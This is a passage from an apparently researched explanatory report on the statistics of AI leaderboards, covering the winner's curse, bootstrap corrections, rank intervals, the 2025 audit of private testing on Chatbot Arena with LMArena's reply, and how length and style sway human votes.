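Most of the inflation comes from the first few extra variants. Going from one independent variant to ten adds 2.9 points to the best score, while going from ten to a hundred adds only another 1.8. Benchmark size matters more than the number of variants. With 50 tasks instead of 500, the standard error is about three times as large, and the best of ten independent variants would score 9 points too high.

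The table assumes that the variants are equally good, which is close to the worst case. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) simulated thousands of contests between two models with true success rates of 50% and 50.5% on 500 tasks. The winner scored 51.5% on average, although its true rate averaged 50.3%, and the weaker model won 43% of the time. With a true gap of 10 points, the winner's score exceeded its true rate by less than a hundredth of a point on average, because the better model almost always won regardless of luck. The winner's score is therefore most inflated when the competitors are close, as the leaders of most AI rankings are.

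### Public rankings and hidden variants

Even without misconduct, the top score on a leaderboard of many developers' models tends to be too high because luck helped it reach the top, an effect called the winner's curse. All the scores are public, so a statistician can use them to estimate how much luck raised the top one. When a developer tests ten variants and publishes only the best score, that score tends to be inflated in the same way, but outsiders can't see the other nine scores or tell whether the published score was the only one or the highest of ten.

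Developers have to choose among variants somehow, and picking the one with the highest score is reasonable because, if the variants really differ, that one is more likely to be good. The problem is publishing the same score that decided the choice. Running the chosen variant on fresh tasks would remove the bias, because luck on those tasks played no part in the choice. A developer that knows this and still presents the winning score as an ordinary measurement is making a misleading claim, while one that has never thought about it is being careless.

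Hidden variants also give their developer an advantage over rivals. Suppose one company enters the best of ten variants and another enters its only model. If all eleven models are equally good and their errors are independent, the first company will finish ahead ten times out of eleven. Private selection also inflates the top score beyond what public ranking does alone. Suppose twenty developers have equally good models with a true rate of 78% and independent errors. If each submits one model to the 500-task benchmark, the top score will be about 3.5 points too high. If each submits the best of ten variants, the top score will be the highest of 200 and about 5.1 points too high.

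### Estimating the luck in a public ranking

The ideal way to measure the curse would be to rerun a leaderboard many times with new tasks and see how far each winner fell back. Since nobody has the new tasks, Xu and colleagues imitated the reruns by resampling the old ones, a technique known as the bootstrap. Their main case was SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software repairs, with the results of 173 entries as they stood in February 2026. An entry is a model together with its harness. A computer repeated these steps 5,000 times:

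1. Draw 268 tasks at random from the 500, returning each task to the pool after drawing it, so that some tasks appear more than once. Keep all 173 results for a task together, which preserves the entries' tendency to fail the same tasks.
2. Rank the entries by their scores on the drawn tasks.
3. Record how far the winner's score on the drawn tasks exceeds the same entry's score on all 500.

The average of these excesses estimates the winner's luck on a 268-task benchmark. Multiplying that average by √(268/500), or about 0.73, gives the estimate for a 500-task benchmark. The same procedure gives a correction for second place, third place and so on.

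Each draw uses 268 tasks rather than 500 because small gaps between close entries in the original data are partly luck, and with full-size draws too much of that luck would count as real difference. Smaller draws add enough noise to shuffle nearly tied entries while mostly leaving distant ones in order. In a simulation modelled on SWE-bench Verified, where the researchers knew every entry's true success rate, the smaller draws removed about 85% of the winner's excess, compared with about 68% for full-size draws.

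Two entries, both using Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus but in different harnesses, tied for first on the real leaderboard with 79.2%. The correction for first place was 1.12 points. Because of the tie, Xu and colleagues subtracted the average of the corrections for first and second place, 0.90 points, from each score, which lowered both to 78.3%. They also found that the benchmark's top score rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points. Seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points.

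Those seven records may still reflect real progress. The 0.9-point correction applies to the leaders of early 2026, and it estimates the luck in a score rather than in a lead. Scores just below the top also tend to be too high, so correcting for luck shrinks leads less than scores. The corrections reduced the gap between first and fifth place only from 2.40 points to 2.13. Still, a typical new record beat the previous one by about as much as the luck in a winning score, so it is weak evidence of progress by itself. Even if all entries were equally good, some would set new records for a while by being luckier than those before them.

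Xu and colleagues applied the method to 14 benchmarks. The correction to the leader's score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded 1 point on seven of them. Five of the 14 show how much the correction depends on the number of tasks and the closeness of the contest. The last column gives the number of entries that the method could not clearly separate from the leader.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Entries | Top score | Correction (points) | Entries in leading group |
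|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, following instructions | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 3.86 | 19 |
| Tau2, airline customer service | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 3.07 | 5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 0.90 | 13 |
| Tau2, telecom customer service | 114 | 7 | 98.3% | 0.18 | 1 |
| WildBench, requests from real users | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 0.09 | 2 |

The most persuasive evidence for the curse needs very little theory. The researchers split each benchmark's tasks at random into two halves, picked the winner on one half and looked up its score on the other. They did this 200 times per benchmark. The average error in the winner's score was 2.38 points across the 14 benchmarks, and the correction cut it to 0.73. On SWE-bench Verified, the error fell from 1.96 points to 0.18. Errors on a full benchmark would be smaller, because halving the tasks makes the curse about 1.4 times as large.

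The correction works better on average than in single cases. On the LiveBench instruction test, the winner's score was still 3.2 points too high after correction, while on the Tau2 airline test the method overcorrected by 1.6 points. It made the average error worse for third place on LiveBench's language test. The correction also does not remove ordinary noise. In the simulation, the typical error in the winner's score, counting errors in both directions, fell only from 1.97 points to 1.55. A corrected score of 78.3% is a fairer estimate than the uncorrected 79.2%, but it could easily be a point or two off.

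The method also relies on simplifications. It treats the tasks as independent draws from a large pool, but the 500 repairs come from only 12 software projects. The proof assumes that models fall into groups of exactly equal ability with clear gaps between the groups. When a leader really is far ahead, the method may subtract for luck that did not contribute to its score. It treats each recorded answer as fixed, so it misses the variation that a second run would reveal. It also corrects only for competition among the 173 published entries, so if one of them was the best of twenty private tries, the method does not account for the other nineteen.

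### Rank intervals and tiers

If the top scores contain that much luck, the order of the models is uncertain too. A rank interval, such as Arena's "rank spread", is the range of places a model could plausibly hold. Xu and colleagues computed theirs by ranking the entries in each of the same 5,000 resamples and keeping the middle 80% of each entry's places. The two leaders on SWE-bench Verified came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the resamples, and the third-placed entry came first in 26.4%. The leaders' intervals ran from first to sixth place, and those of two entries tied for ninth ran from fifth to 21st.

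A tier is a group of models whose order can't be determined from the data. The researchers built each tier by going down the list and adding entries as long as all the rank intervals in the tier still shared at least one place. The leading tier on SWE-bench Verified contained 13 of the 173 entries, and any of those 13 could plausibly have been sixth. Twelve of the 14 benchmarks had more than one entry in the leading tier.

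The count of 13 entries in the leading tier depends on choices with no single right answer. Keeping 95% of each entry's finishes instead of 80% raises it to 24, and keeping 99% raises it to 29. If results on tasks from the same software project are correlated, the count falls to four, although the correction for first place hardly changes. The evidence that several entries were too close to separate is therefore stronger than the evidence for any exact count.

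Other statisticians build rank intervals from direct comparisons between models. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) treats the order of two models as resolved only if the plausible range for the difference between them excludes zero. It then finds a model's rank interval by counting how many models are clearly better and how many are clearly worse, much as Arena does. This approach can be safer when models are tied. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, simulated leaderboards with true ties and found that intervals from ordinary resampling contained the true ranks only 66% of the time, while intervals built from pairwise tests did so 98% of the time. Xu and colleagues chose smaller resamples partly because of ties, but they too present their intervals as summaries of the resampling and do not guarantee how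 often the intervals will contain the true ranks.

The right width for the intervals also depends on what a "new test" means. Neuhof and Benjamini (*Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, 2026) compared 15 models on the subjects of the MMLU exam, with 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the instructions. When they counted every combination of question and wording as a separate observation, each model had one definite rank. When they treated the subjects as the sample, several intervals overlapped, and three models could each have been fourth. A company that will use a model in a field the exam doesn't cover needs the wider intervals, because a model strong in one subject can be weak in another.

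A statistically significant difference can also be too small to matter. Some of the middle-ranked models in the MMLU comparison had nearly the same accuracy and could be told apart only because there were so many observations. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest setting a margin, such as 2 points, and calling one model better only if the data show that its lead exceeds that margin.

### How many hidden tries a lead can survive

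Correcting for hidden variants would require knowing how many there were and how closely their scores were correlated, which usually only the developer knows. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) instead asked how many variants a developer could have tried before luck became a plausible explanation for a published lead over a rival. They took the idea from the psychologist Robert Rosenthal, who asked in 1979 how many unpublished failures it would take to overturn a published finding.

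Yang and Chen start with z, the lead divided by its standard error. They then assume that none of the developer's variants is truly better than the rival. A false lead is most likely when all the variants are exactly as good as the rival, so they use that case to calculate how often the best of k variants would lead by at least the published amount. The lead has statistical support at k tries if this would happen no more than 5% of the time.

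The top model on the original Open LLM Leaderboard led the next model from another developer by 2.61 standard errors. A single model no better than its rival would achieve such a lead about 0.45% of the time. If the leads of different variants were independent, the chance that at least one of k would do so, 1 − (1 − 0.0045)^k, would stay below 5% up to 11 tries. Correlated variants offer fewer real chances, so the lead survives more of them. In the limit, a hundred identical copies would all get the same score and give luck no extra opportunity. The answer is therefore a curve, with a different number of tries for each assumed correlation. Four points on the curve for this lead are:

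| Lowest correlation between any two variants | Tries the lead survives | Tries after allowing for errors in the inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 13 | 7 |
| 0.56 | 17 | 8 |
| 0.71 | 30 | 11 |
| 0.86 | 165 | 30 |

The last column is more cautious because the standard error of the lead and the model's correlation with its rival are both estimates. If the lowest correlation is 0.56, the claim to first place holds under every version of the calculation when the developer tried five variants, and under none when it tried twenty. Yang and Chen use the lowest correlation instead of the average because one unusual variant among many near-copies hardly changes the average but still gives the developer another chance at a lucky score.

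The researchers also tried to estimate realistic correlations. In 12 families of related models on the leaderboard, the average correlation between two members' scores ranged from 0.66 to 0.86, with a median of 0.71. At a correlation of 0.7, the best score among ten variants in the 500-task example would be about 1.6 points too high. The researchers also trained 80 variants of their own. Most families of these variants had typical correlations between 0.42 and 0.58, but one trained on preferences between answers reached 0.81.

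It is easy to use the wrong correlation when estimating the winner's curse. In one model family, two variants typically had a correlation of 0.90 across all questions pooled, but only 0.46 on the score used to rank them. That score gave equal weight to MMLU, which has 14,042 questions, and GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems. GSM8K produced 91% of the chance variation in the combined score, and the variants agreed much less on it. Yet when Yang and Chen allowed for a different choice of MMLU subjects, the correlation of the ranking scores rose to 0.92. Someone who assumes that sibling models are "basically the same" may therefore underestimate the winner's curse, but by how much depends on whether a new test could cover different subjects or only ask new questions on the same ones.

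On Chatbot Arena, different variants get different requests from different voters, so their errors have fewer causes in common. Yang and Chen found correlations close to zero between the Arena scores of models from the same developer, though they warn that this partly results from how the ratings are constructed. If the same holds for private variants, each extra one tested there raises the expected best score almost as much as an independent try would.

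The noisier a test is, the more a developer can gain by picking the best of many scores. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) notes that when a language model grades the answers, the usual error bars omit the variation caused by the choice of grading model and the wording of its instructions. Adding more tasks doesn't remove this noise. Using Chatbot Arena data, Messing found that a test procedure designed to average it out reduced the possible gain from gaming by about 43%. According to Yang and Chen, the gain for a developer with 27 variants fell from 56 rating points to 32.

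### Most neighbouring ranks were already too close to call

Yang and Chen examined 394 claims on the original Open LLM Leaderboard, each of the form "this model is better than the next one down from another developer". Even if every developer had tried only one model, 391 of the claims lacked statistical support. A lead must be at least 1.645 standard errors to pass the usual 5% test, and the median lead was 0.17. When the main method allowed for 27 hidden variants with a lowest correlation of 0.56, it did not support two of the remaining three claims, and it could not judge the third because the two models were too alike. A cruder correction that works for any correlation still supported the third claim.

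Neighbours on a list of 395 models are bound to have close scores, so the result is less damning than it sounds. A ranking can separate the top from the middle even if it can't separate 200th place from 201st. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, tested 40 pairs of models from the same leaderboard and found that the data could tell 29 pairs apart and left 11 unresolved. Among the top ten on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, four of the nine neighbouring pairs were unresolved, or six of nine if questions on the same subject tend to go right or wrong together. Kotawala's standard was also demanding, since it required enough questions to detect a gap of the observed size 80% of the time.

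A lack of support is not evidence that a claim is false. The model ranked higher is still the better bet, if only slightly, and Yang and Chen say that their results do not show whether any developer tested in secret. They took the figure of 27 from Meta's tests on Chatbot Arena, a different kind of leaderboard, and nobody outside the big laboratories has measured how closely their private variants are correlated. The calculation also holds only if the developer fixed its set of variants before seeing any results. A developer that trains a new variant in response to the scores and tests again can gain more than the curve shows. When a lead does pass, the result supports the conclusion that at least one of the developer's variants is better than the rival, but that variant may not be the one the developer submitted.

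### How large a gap luck can explain

Luck alone can explain much of the order at the top of a close ranking. The ranges on the DeepSWE leaderboard correspond to a standard error of about 2 points. If three identical models had independent errors of that size, first place would lead second by 1.7 points on average. Muse Spark led Astra by 1.3 points, a gap that luck could have produced without better engineering or worse conduct.

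Luck can also explain why a winning score drops when somebody repeats the test with new tasks. A drop of one to three points is unremarkable on a test with several hundred tasks, and luck could explain even nine points on a test with 50. But it could not explain o3's drop on FrontierMath, even if the announced score were the best of a hundred independent variants. With a true success rate of 10%, the best variant would average only about 16% on 180 problems, well below the announced 25%. If the model and the conditions are the same and a score still falls by 10 or 15 points on several hundred new tasks, leaked answers or tuning to the test are likelier causes than luck.

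## Private testing on Chatbot Arena: the 2025 audit and the reply

Chatbot Arena scored model variants in private, which allowed a developer to pick the luckiest of many hidden scores. In spring 2025 Singh and colleagues charged that a few large companies were using this service far more than anyone else, publishing their best result and withdrawing the rest. They also said the site gave the same companies more votes and more data. LMArena, which operates the site, answered point by point in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*.

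Both sides had interests to defend. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, whose Command and Aya models compete on the leaderboard. Willison lists others from Ai2, which also has models there, and from universities including Princeton and Stanford. LMArena was defending its main product, a ranking that, by Willison's account, investors were using to judge investments worth billions of dollars.

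The audit covers 2 million battles (single contests between two models), 243 models and 42 developers. About 1.8 million of the battles are older ones, which the researchers used to track how visitors' requests had changed. They could not use these to find private tests, because LMArena appears to remove such tests from the data it releases. Their findings on private testing come from 5,864 battles they collected themselves between January and March 2025, at about 150 a day.

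### Counting the hidden variants

The researchers wrote a script that entered battles like an ordinary visitor and asked the two hidden models who they were and who had trained them. LMArena discards votes from battles in which a model reveals its identity, so the questions did not affect the ranking. As an extra precaution, the script then asked something trivial, such as the capital of England, and voted for a tie. A model codenamed "kronus" answered 73 times that it was Llama, trained by Meta.

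By this method, Singh and colleagues found 27 private models from Meta, ten from Google, seven from Amazon and four from Cohere. The other companies they identified had one or two each, and academic laboratories had none. A smaller search of the site's ranking for models that read images found another 16 from Meta. Fourteen codenames remained unidentified.

A model's description of its own maker is imperfect evidence. Several of LMArena's experimental systems identified themselves as ChatGPT, and the models behind seven of Meta's 27 codenames gave only one to four answers each. But those behind the other 20 identified their maker at least eight times each, and LMArena, which knows who submitted every model, did not dispute the count. The abstract of the version presented at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, keeps the number but attributes it to "one provider" instead of naming Meta.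 The count comes from a quarter in which Meta was preparing a major launch, so it does not show that Meta usually tested more than its rivals.

The audit also does not show that Meta published its highest score. The researchers never saw the private results, and the 27 models may not all have been candidates for the same leaderboard entry. Meta launched two Llama 4 models in April 2025, and some of the variants may have been successive drafts. The best evidence that Meta chose its entry to appeal to voters is that, at launch, it entered a chat version of Maverick that nobody could download.

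For other companies, the evidence is circumstantial. A Google model took first place on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model displaced it on 20 November, and a different Google model took the lead a day later. Singh and colleagues think a company is unlikely to lead twice in a week without testing several variants at once. They are probably right, although a quick update to a single model could produce the same sequence.

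### Who was allowed to test

The paper describes private testing as an undisclosed policy that benefited preferred companies. LMArena replied that its rules for unreleased models had been public since 1 March 2024. It said that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had capacity for, and that large laboratories submitted more because they developed more. It added that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI.

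Private testing was common. About two years after the site began, LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counted more than 300 pre-release tests alongside more than 400 public models. Nobody has shown a case of LMArena turning a developer away.

Some developers may not have known about the service. In the same reply, LMArena promised that a future version of its policy would "explicitly state" that every developer may test multiple variants, which implies that the existing version did not. According to their NeurIPS slides, Singh, Nan and colleagues learned of private testing from submitting models themselves. A small laboratory that had only read the rules could easily have assumed that each model was allowed only one entry.

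The nine Cohere tests are weaker evidence for LMArena's case than they seem. The researchers had found six Cohere variants across the two rankings, but their search ended in March, while LMArena's count of nine continued into the spring. They also say that the four on the main ranking were part of their experiments for the audit, and that Cohere had never submitted a private variant before. Cohere could get nine tests once its staff knew to ask, which supports LMArena's claim that access was open but gives little indication of how many other developers knew.

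Limited capacity also leaves LMArena room to choose which testing requests to satisfy. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, it said that it tries to satisfy all requests for testing "within our capacity". The site has a limited number of visitors each day, so battles that go to one company's 27th variant leave fewer for other models.

### Lucky variants and better variants

The paper's most disputed claim, that private testing could add about 100 points to an Arena score, came from a simulation. The researchers imagined a developer whose variants have true scores that follow a bell curve centered on 1,200. They drew between one and 50 variants at random, recorded the highest score, and averaged the results over 100 runs.

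The paper gives two inconsistent results for the same graph. The main text reports a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, while an appendix reports 50 points from twenty. With the same spread in true scores, twenty variants must produce a larger gain than ten. The first result would require a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of about 65 points, and the second about 27. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note supporting LMArena's side, objects that the outcome depends entirely on this spread, which the researchers chose. The objection is correct for both results.

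How large the gain really is depends on two things, luck in the voting and true differences between the variants. Luck is the easier one to calculate. For a model in evenly matched battles, the standard error of its Arena score after n votes is

standard error ≈ 347 / √n

The 347 comes from converting votes into Arena points. When n votes split evenly, the estimated log-odds of winning (the natural logarithm of the odds) have an error of 2/√n. One unit of log-odds is worth 400/ln 10, or about 174, Arena points, so the error is about 347/√n points.

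With 3,000 votes, the error is 6.3 points. The winner's-curse multiplier c is 2.0 for 27 independent variants, so a developer that tested 27 identical copies of one model and published the best score would gain about 13 points from luck alone. That would make the model appear to win 52% of its contests against an equal opponent. With only 1,000 votes per copy, the gain would be about 22 points.

The two sides' estimates of the gain from private testing were fairly close. LMArena estimated about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues calculated nearly 18 points for 50 identical variants, using an approximation that runs somewhat high. The exact bell-curve calculation gives 14.

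Variants of a real model are not identical, however, so part of the gain is usually real improvement. If the true scores have standard deviation s and the voting error is e, the winner's score exceeds the average variant's by

c × √(s² + e²)

where c is again 2.0 for 27 variants. The share of this gain that is luck is e² / (s² + e²). The table divides the gain for 27 variants with 3,000 votes each.

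| Standard deviation of true scores | Total gain | Real improvement | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| 10 | 24 | 17 | 7 |
| 20 | 42 | 38 | 4 |
| 40 | 81 | 79 | 2 |

A gain of 100 points is possible only if the variants differ greatly, and then nearly all of it comes from publishing a model that voters really do prefer. The paper's appendix calls the whole gain a selection bias that persists however many votes are cast. "Bias" is the wrong word for the part that persists, because a score that correctly describes the published model isn't biased. *Feedback on Figure 7* is right that the simulation doesn't separate this part from the part that more votes would remove.

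Nobody outside the companies knows how much their variants differ. Yang and Chen reported a 56-point gain for a developer with 27 variants. In this calculation, that gain would fit a standard deviation of about 27 points, with luck contributing only 3 points of the gain.

Private testing can be unfair to rivals even when it leads to a real improvement. A developer without access to the voters has to choose among its variants with internal tests, which may not show which one voters will like. In another of the paper's simulations, a company whose models are weaker on average overtakes a stronger rival by testing several variants and entering the best, while the rival enters only one. LMArena replied that a good benchmark should help people find the best model. That is a fair defence of private testing, provided that every developer knows about it and that the best model is judged by more than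 voters' preferences.

### Two tests on the live site

The researchers also tried private testing themselves. In March 2025 they submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model, without telling LMArena that the copies were the same. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four models ranked between them on the leaderboard.

LMArena objected that the paper had left out the confidence intervals. It gave the scores as 1069, plus or minus 27, and 1054, plus or minus about 20. Because the intervals overlap, it said, there was no evidence that the two entries differed in underlying performance.

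That is true, but the researchers knew the entries were identical and wanted to see how far apart chance would put two copies of one model. With intervals that wide, the gap has a standard error of about 17 points, so two copies would typically land about 14 points apart, close to the observed gap. A developer that published the better of the two would gain about 7 points on average. The experiment thus shows the winner's curse at roughly the size theory predicts for scores this uncertain. Its weakness is that the scores were unusually uncertain. Ranges of 20 to 27 points correspond to roughly 600 to 1,200 evenly split votes, well short of the 3,000 in LMArena's estimate, and with more votes the copies' scores would have been closer.

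The second test used two different variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both finalists in Cohere's internal selection. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models ranked between them. If these scores were about as uncertain as the first pair, the 38-point gap is a little over twice its standard error, and some of it is probably real. But the paper describes the figures as the extreme ends of the scores the two models obtained, so the gap looks larger than it would with typical scores. One pair is also too few to establish how much a company's finalists usually differ. Still, the result makes it believable that variants differ by tens of points, and therefore that the gain from private testing is well above 13 points.

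### Whether the luck fades in time

LMArena's strongest argument is that a lucky score fades after a model's release, because the site keeps showing the model to new visitors, whose votes dilute the lucky ones. If a variant won with 3,000 votes and a 13-point lucky excess, another 3,000 votes would cut the expected excess to about 6 points, and another 27,000 would cut it to about 1.

However, a developer announces its score at launch, when few new votes have arrived. LMArena says it used to list a pre-tested model once the model had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing. A launch score could therefore be based entirely on the votes the developer had used to choose which variant to release. If a developer tested 27 identical variants, the highest score at 2,000 votes would be expected to exceed their true score by between 15 and 16 points. The excess would fade over the following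 weeks, but newspapers and investors would already have seen the higher score.

A bonus of that size can reorder closely ranked models, but it can't turn a mediocre model into a leading one. It would have moved a model up several places in the November 2026 ranking, where 11 points separated fourth place from tenth.

### Unequal battles and unequal data

Private variants also provide data to their developer, because every battle sends a visitor's request to the company that runs the model. When Cohere went from one variant to three, the share of requests it could collect rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

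Chatbot Arena does not show all models equally often. Singh and colleagues measured the share of each day's battles that included each model, and recorded the highest figure for each developer. A private Google variant called "enigma" appeared in 52 of the 152 battles they collected on 31 January 2025, or 34%. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 also reached 34%, one day after the date in the model's full name. The highest figures were 22% for xAI, 18% for Meta and 3.3% for Reka, a small start-up.

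These peaks exaggerate the usual differences. Each is the highest of several noisy daily figures, and a company with many models has more chances to get a high one, so the winner's curse affects the audit's own measure. Still, chance can't explain the gap between 3% and 34% in samples of 100 or more battles. LMArena did not deny the differences but said it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. The researchers note that new models also get extra battles.

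This policy is better for visitors than for measurement. In a 2024 paper, the site's organisers had proposed favouring the pairs of models whose next vote would most reduce the uncertainty in the ranking, but the researchers found no evidence that the site was doing so. Extra battles make a model's score more precise sooner and give its developer more requests to study, though they don't in themselves raise the score.

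The paper estimates that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data from the site and Google 19.2%. Together with Meta and Anthropic, they had received 62.8%, 68 times the combined share of Ai2, Stanford, Princeton, Berkeley and similar laboratories. Another rule widens the gap, because a developer that runs its own model sees every request sent to it, while one whose model runs on somebody else's computers may ask for only 20% of the data involving that model.

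The two sides also disagreed about how much of the leaderboard belongs to open models, though their numbers nearly match when they count the same models. LMArena disputed a figure of 8.8% and said the correct one was 40.9%. The difference comes mostly from how each side defines "open". The researchers reserve "open-source" for models under permissive licences such as MIT or Apache 2.0, and put models such as Llama and Gemma, which anyone can download under more restrictive terms, in a separate "open-weight" group. LMArena counted both groups. Singh and colleagues report that proprietary developers receive 61.4% of the data (in their conference slides) and open-weight models 29.7% (in the abstract). That leaves 8.9% for open-source models and 38.6% for the two open groups together, close to LMArena's figure. LMArena was right that 8.8% alone would mislead readers about how many freely available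 models the site tests, but the larger figure does not undermine the finding that a few companies receive most of the data.

### What training on Arena data does

Unequal access to Arena data matters most if training on that data helps a developer climb the ranking. To test this, the researchers trained three versions of a Cohere base model with 7 billion weights, each for the same number of steps. Conversations from Arena battles made up 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples. The rest came from Cohere's own collection, which covers following instructions, mathematics, code and several languages.

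The three versions then answered ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests that LMArena had selected from those its visitors submitted. OpenAI's GPT-4o compared each answer with one from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and picked the better one. The researchers also gave the three versions the MMLU exam.

| Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
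| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The paper's claim of a 112% gain comes from the rise in win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%. The rise is far too large to be chance, since the standard error of a win rate on 500 requests is about 2 points. The versions with Arena data became better at answering the kind of request that visitors make, but they did not improve on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

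LMArena objected that ArenaHard is not the Arena. ArenaHard has a fixed list of questions, and a language model judges the answers instead of human voters. The researchers had chosen it because its rankings correlated at 98.6% with the Arena's. Such a correlation comes from comparing models built in the ordinary way, and it may not hold for a model trained on material so similar to the test. A model could also learn habits that GPT-4o rates more highly than people do. Singh and colleagues partly conceded this point. They reported the gain as one "on the arena distribution" in the earlier abstract, but as a gain on ArenaHard in the conference abstract.

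The experiment also can't show how much of the gain came from Arena data in particular, because none of the three versions trained on an equal amount of ordinary chat data from another source. A company whose training mix already contains plenty of good conversations would probably gain less.

Even so, the effect is large enough that even a small part of it would matter. Raising a win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% against the same opponent is worth about 205 points on the Arena scale. If a tenth of that carried over to human voters, it would exceed the 13 points gained by luck when picking the best of 27 identical variants. The researchers also had only a fraction of the data that the largest companies may hold, and they did not try to find the best training settings. They did not show that any company trains on its Arena data in this way, though they think it likely.

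Such training is more useful because visitors repeat requests. The researchers examined 197,217 single-question conversations that Cohere's models received between November 2024 and April 2025. Removing repeated and nearly identical requests shrank each month's collection by 20% on average, and 7.3% of December's requests reappeared word for word in January. A developer with one month's requests therefore already has a small part of the next month's test and a good idea of the topics in the rest.

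### Models that quietly stopped appearing

The last charge is that LMArena had almost stopped showing many models without announcing it. Its published code listed 47 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had averaged ten battles or fewer between 3 March and 23 April 2025. They called these models "silently deprecated".

The 205 inactive models and the 47 listed as retired seem to overlap, because together they exceed the total of 243. If all 47 were among the inactive models, LMArena had retired about 158 without listing them, still more than three times as many as it had listed. LMArena did not contest the count and said it would mark retired models clearly.

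About 88% or 89% of open models were inactive, compared with 80% of proprietary ones. Much of that gap could have an innocent explanation, since the site gives most battles to new and highly ranked models, and in 2025 most of those were proprietary. Any leaderboard with a limited number of visitors must also stop testing old models at some point.

Retiring a model can distort the ranking if visitors' requests change afterwards, as they did. English fell from over 80% of requests in April 2023 to little more than half in January 2025, while Russian rose from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. A model that was good at Russian but retired in 2023 would keep a score based mostly on English. The researchers simulated the problem with four invented models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first kind and 20% of the time on the second. When the tasks shifted towards the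 second kind after D had retired, all four models were ranked wrongly because the calculation still relied on B's early wins over D. In another simulation, with seven models and too few comparisons linking them, the bottom four were in the wrong order.

These simulations show that retiring models can distort a Bradley–Terry ranking, but the researchers designed them to include the problem. They did not recalculate the real leaderboard to see which models had moved, or show that its network of comparisons had become disconnected. Visitors compare the current leaders with one another every day on the same mix of requests, so the order of those models is probably the least affected. The scores of long-retired models are the least trustworthy, and a chart that uses them to measure progress since 2023 may partly reflect a change in what visitors ask.

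## Ranking by human votes: pleasing voters and being capable

Even if LMArena had given every developer the same access and every model plenty of votes, its ranking would have shown only which answers visitors preferred. People who consult the ranking often have other questions. They may want to know whether a model's answers are correct (the statements are true and the solutions work) or helpful (the answers leave people better able to do what they set out to do).

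The answer that voters prefer may not be correct or helpful. Surge AI, a company that sells ratings by experts, describes an Arena vote in which the winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan was the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The losing answer correctly said that they differed. The round pan covers about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117, so batter meant for the rectangular pan could overflow the round one. A correct answer can also be unhelpful, for instance because it is too terse for the person who asked.

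### What voters can see

People who ask a question usually don't know the answer, and they aren't paid to spend time checking one. They can quickly see its length, layout and confident tone. These are fair clues to the quality of a person's answer, because someone who writes a long, well-organised reply has often taken trouble over it. A language model can easily produce the same signs whether or not it is right. Wu and Aji, in *Style Over Substance*, had crowd workers, experts and language models compare answers with deliberate flaws, and found that the judges were too lenient on factual errors. Goedecke, a blogger, suspects that judging gets harder as models improve. Most people could tell that GPT-3.5 was less clever than they were, but they may not notice when one very capable model overtakes another.

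Length has a large effect on votes. In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten AI agents each trained an assistant from the same small base model, and people at an AI conference and online voted between the assistants' answers without knowing which assistant wrote which. The longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes. It won 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. Some of this preference was surely reasonable, since more than a fifth of the lowest-rated assistant's answers were under 150 characters, which is often too short to be useful.

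Tone also affects votes. Arena's *Sentiment Control* used a language model to sort answers by tone, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some visitors ask a chatbot to make fun of them.

### Style control

Arena's main remedy is style control, a statistical adjustment that tries to separate how an answer looks from what it contains. It adds measures of style to the Bradley–Terry model. If β is the logarithm of a model's strength, the adjusted formula is

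log-odds that A beats B = βA − βB + γ1z1 + γ2z2 + γ3z3 + γ4z4

The four z's describe how the two answers differ in length, headers, bold text and lists. Each γ is the weight that voters give to that difference. For each feature, the difference is

(A's amount − B's amount) / (A's amount + B's amount)

rescaled so that one standard deviation equals 1. Dividing by the sum makes the measure proportional. An answer of 520 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) is barely longer than one of 500, and the fraction is 0.02. An answer of 40 tokens is twice as long as one of 20, and the fraction is 0.33.

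Fitting this formula to the votes gives the style weights and the style-controlled scores, which estimate how well the models would do if their answers always had the same length and layout.

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced the method and reported a weight of 0.249 for length and no more than 0.031 for any other feature. At that weight, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win about 56% of votes between otherwise equal models, which is equivalent to 43 points on the Arena scale. The adjustment changed some models' ranks considerably. Several of them share sixth place in the table because the site counted them as tied.

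| Model | Rank without style control | Rank with style control |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 |
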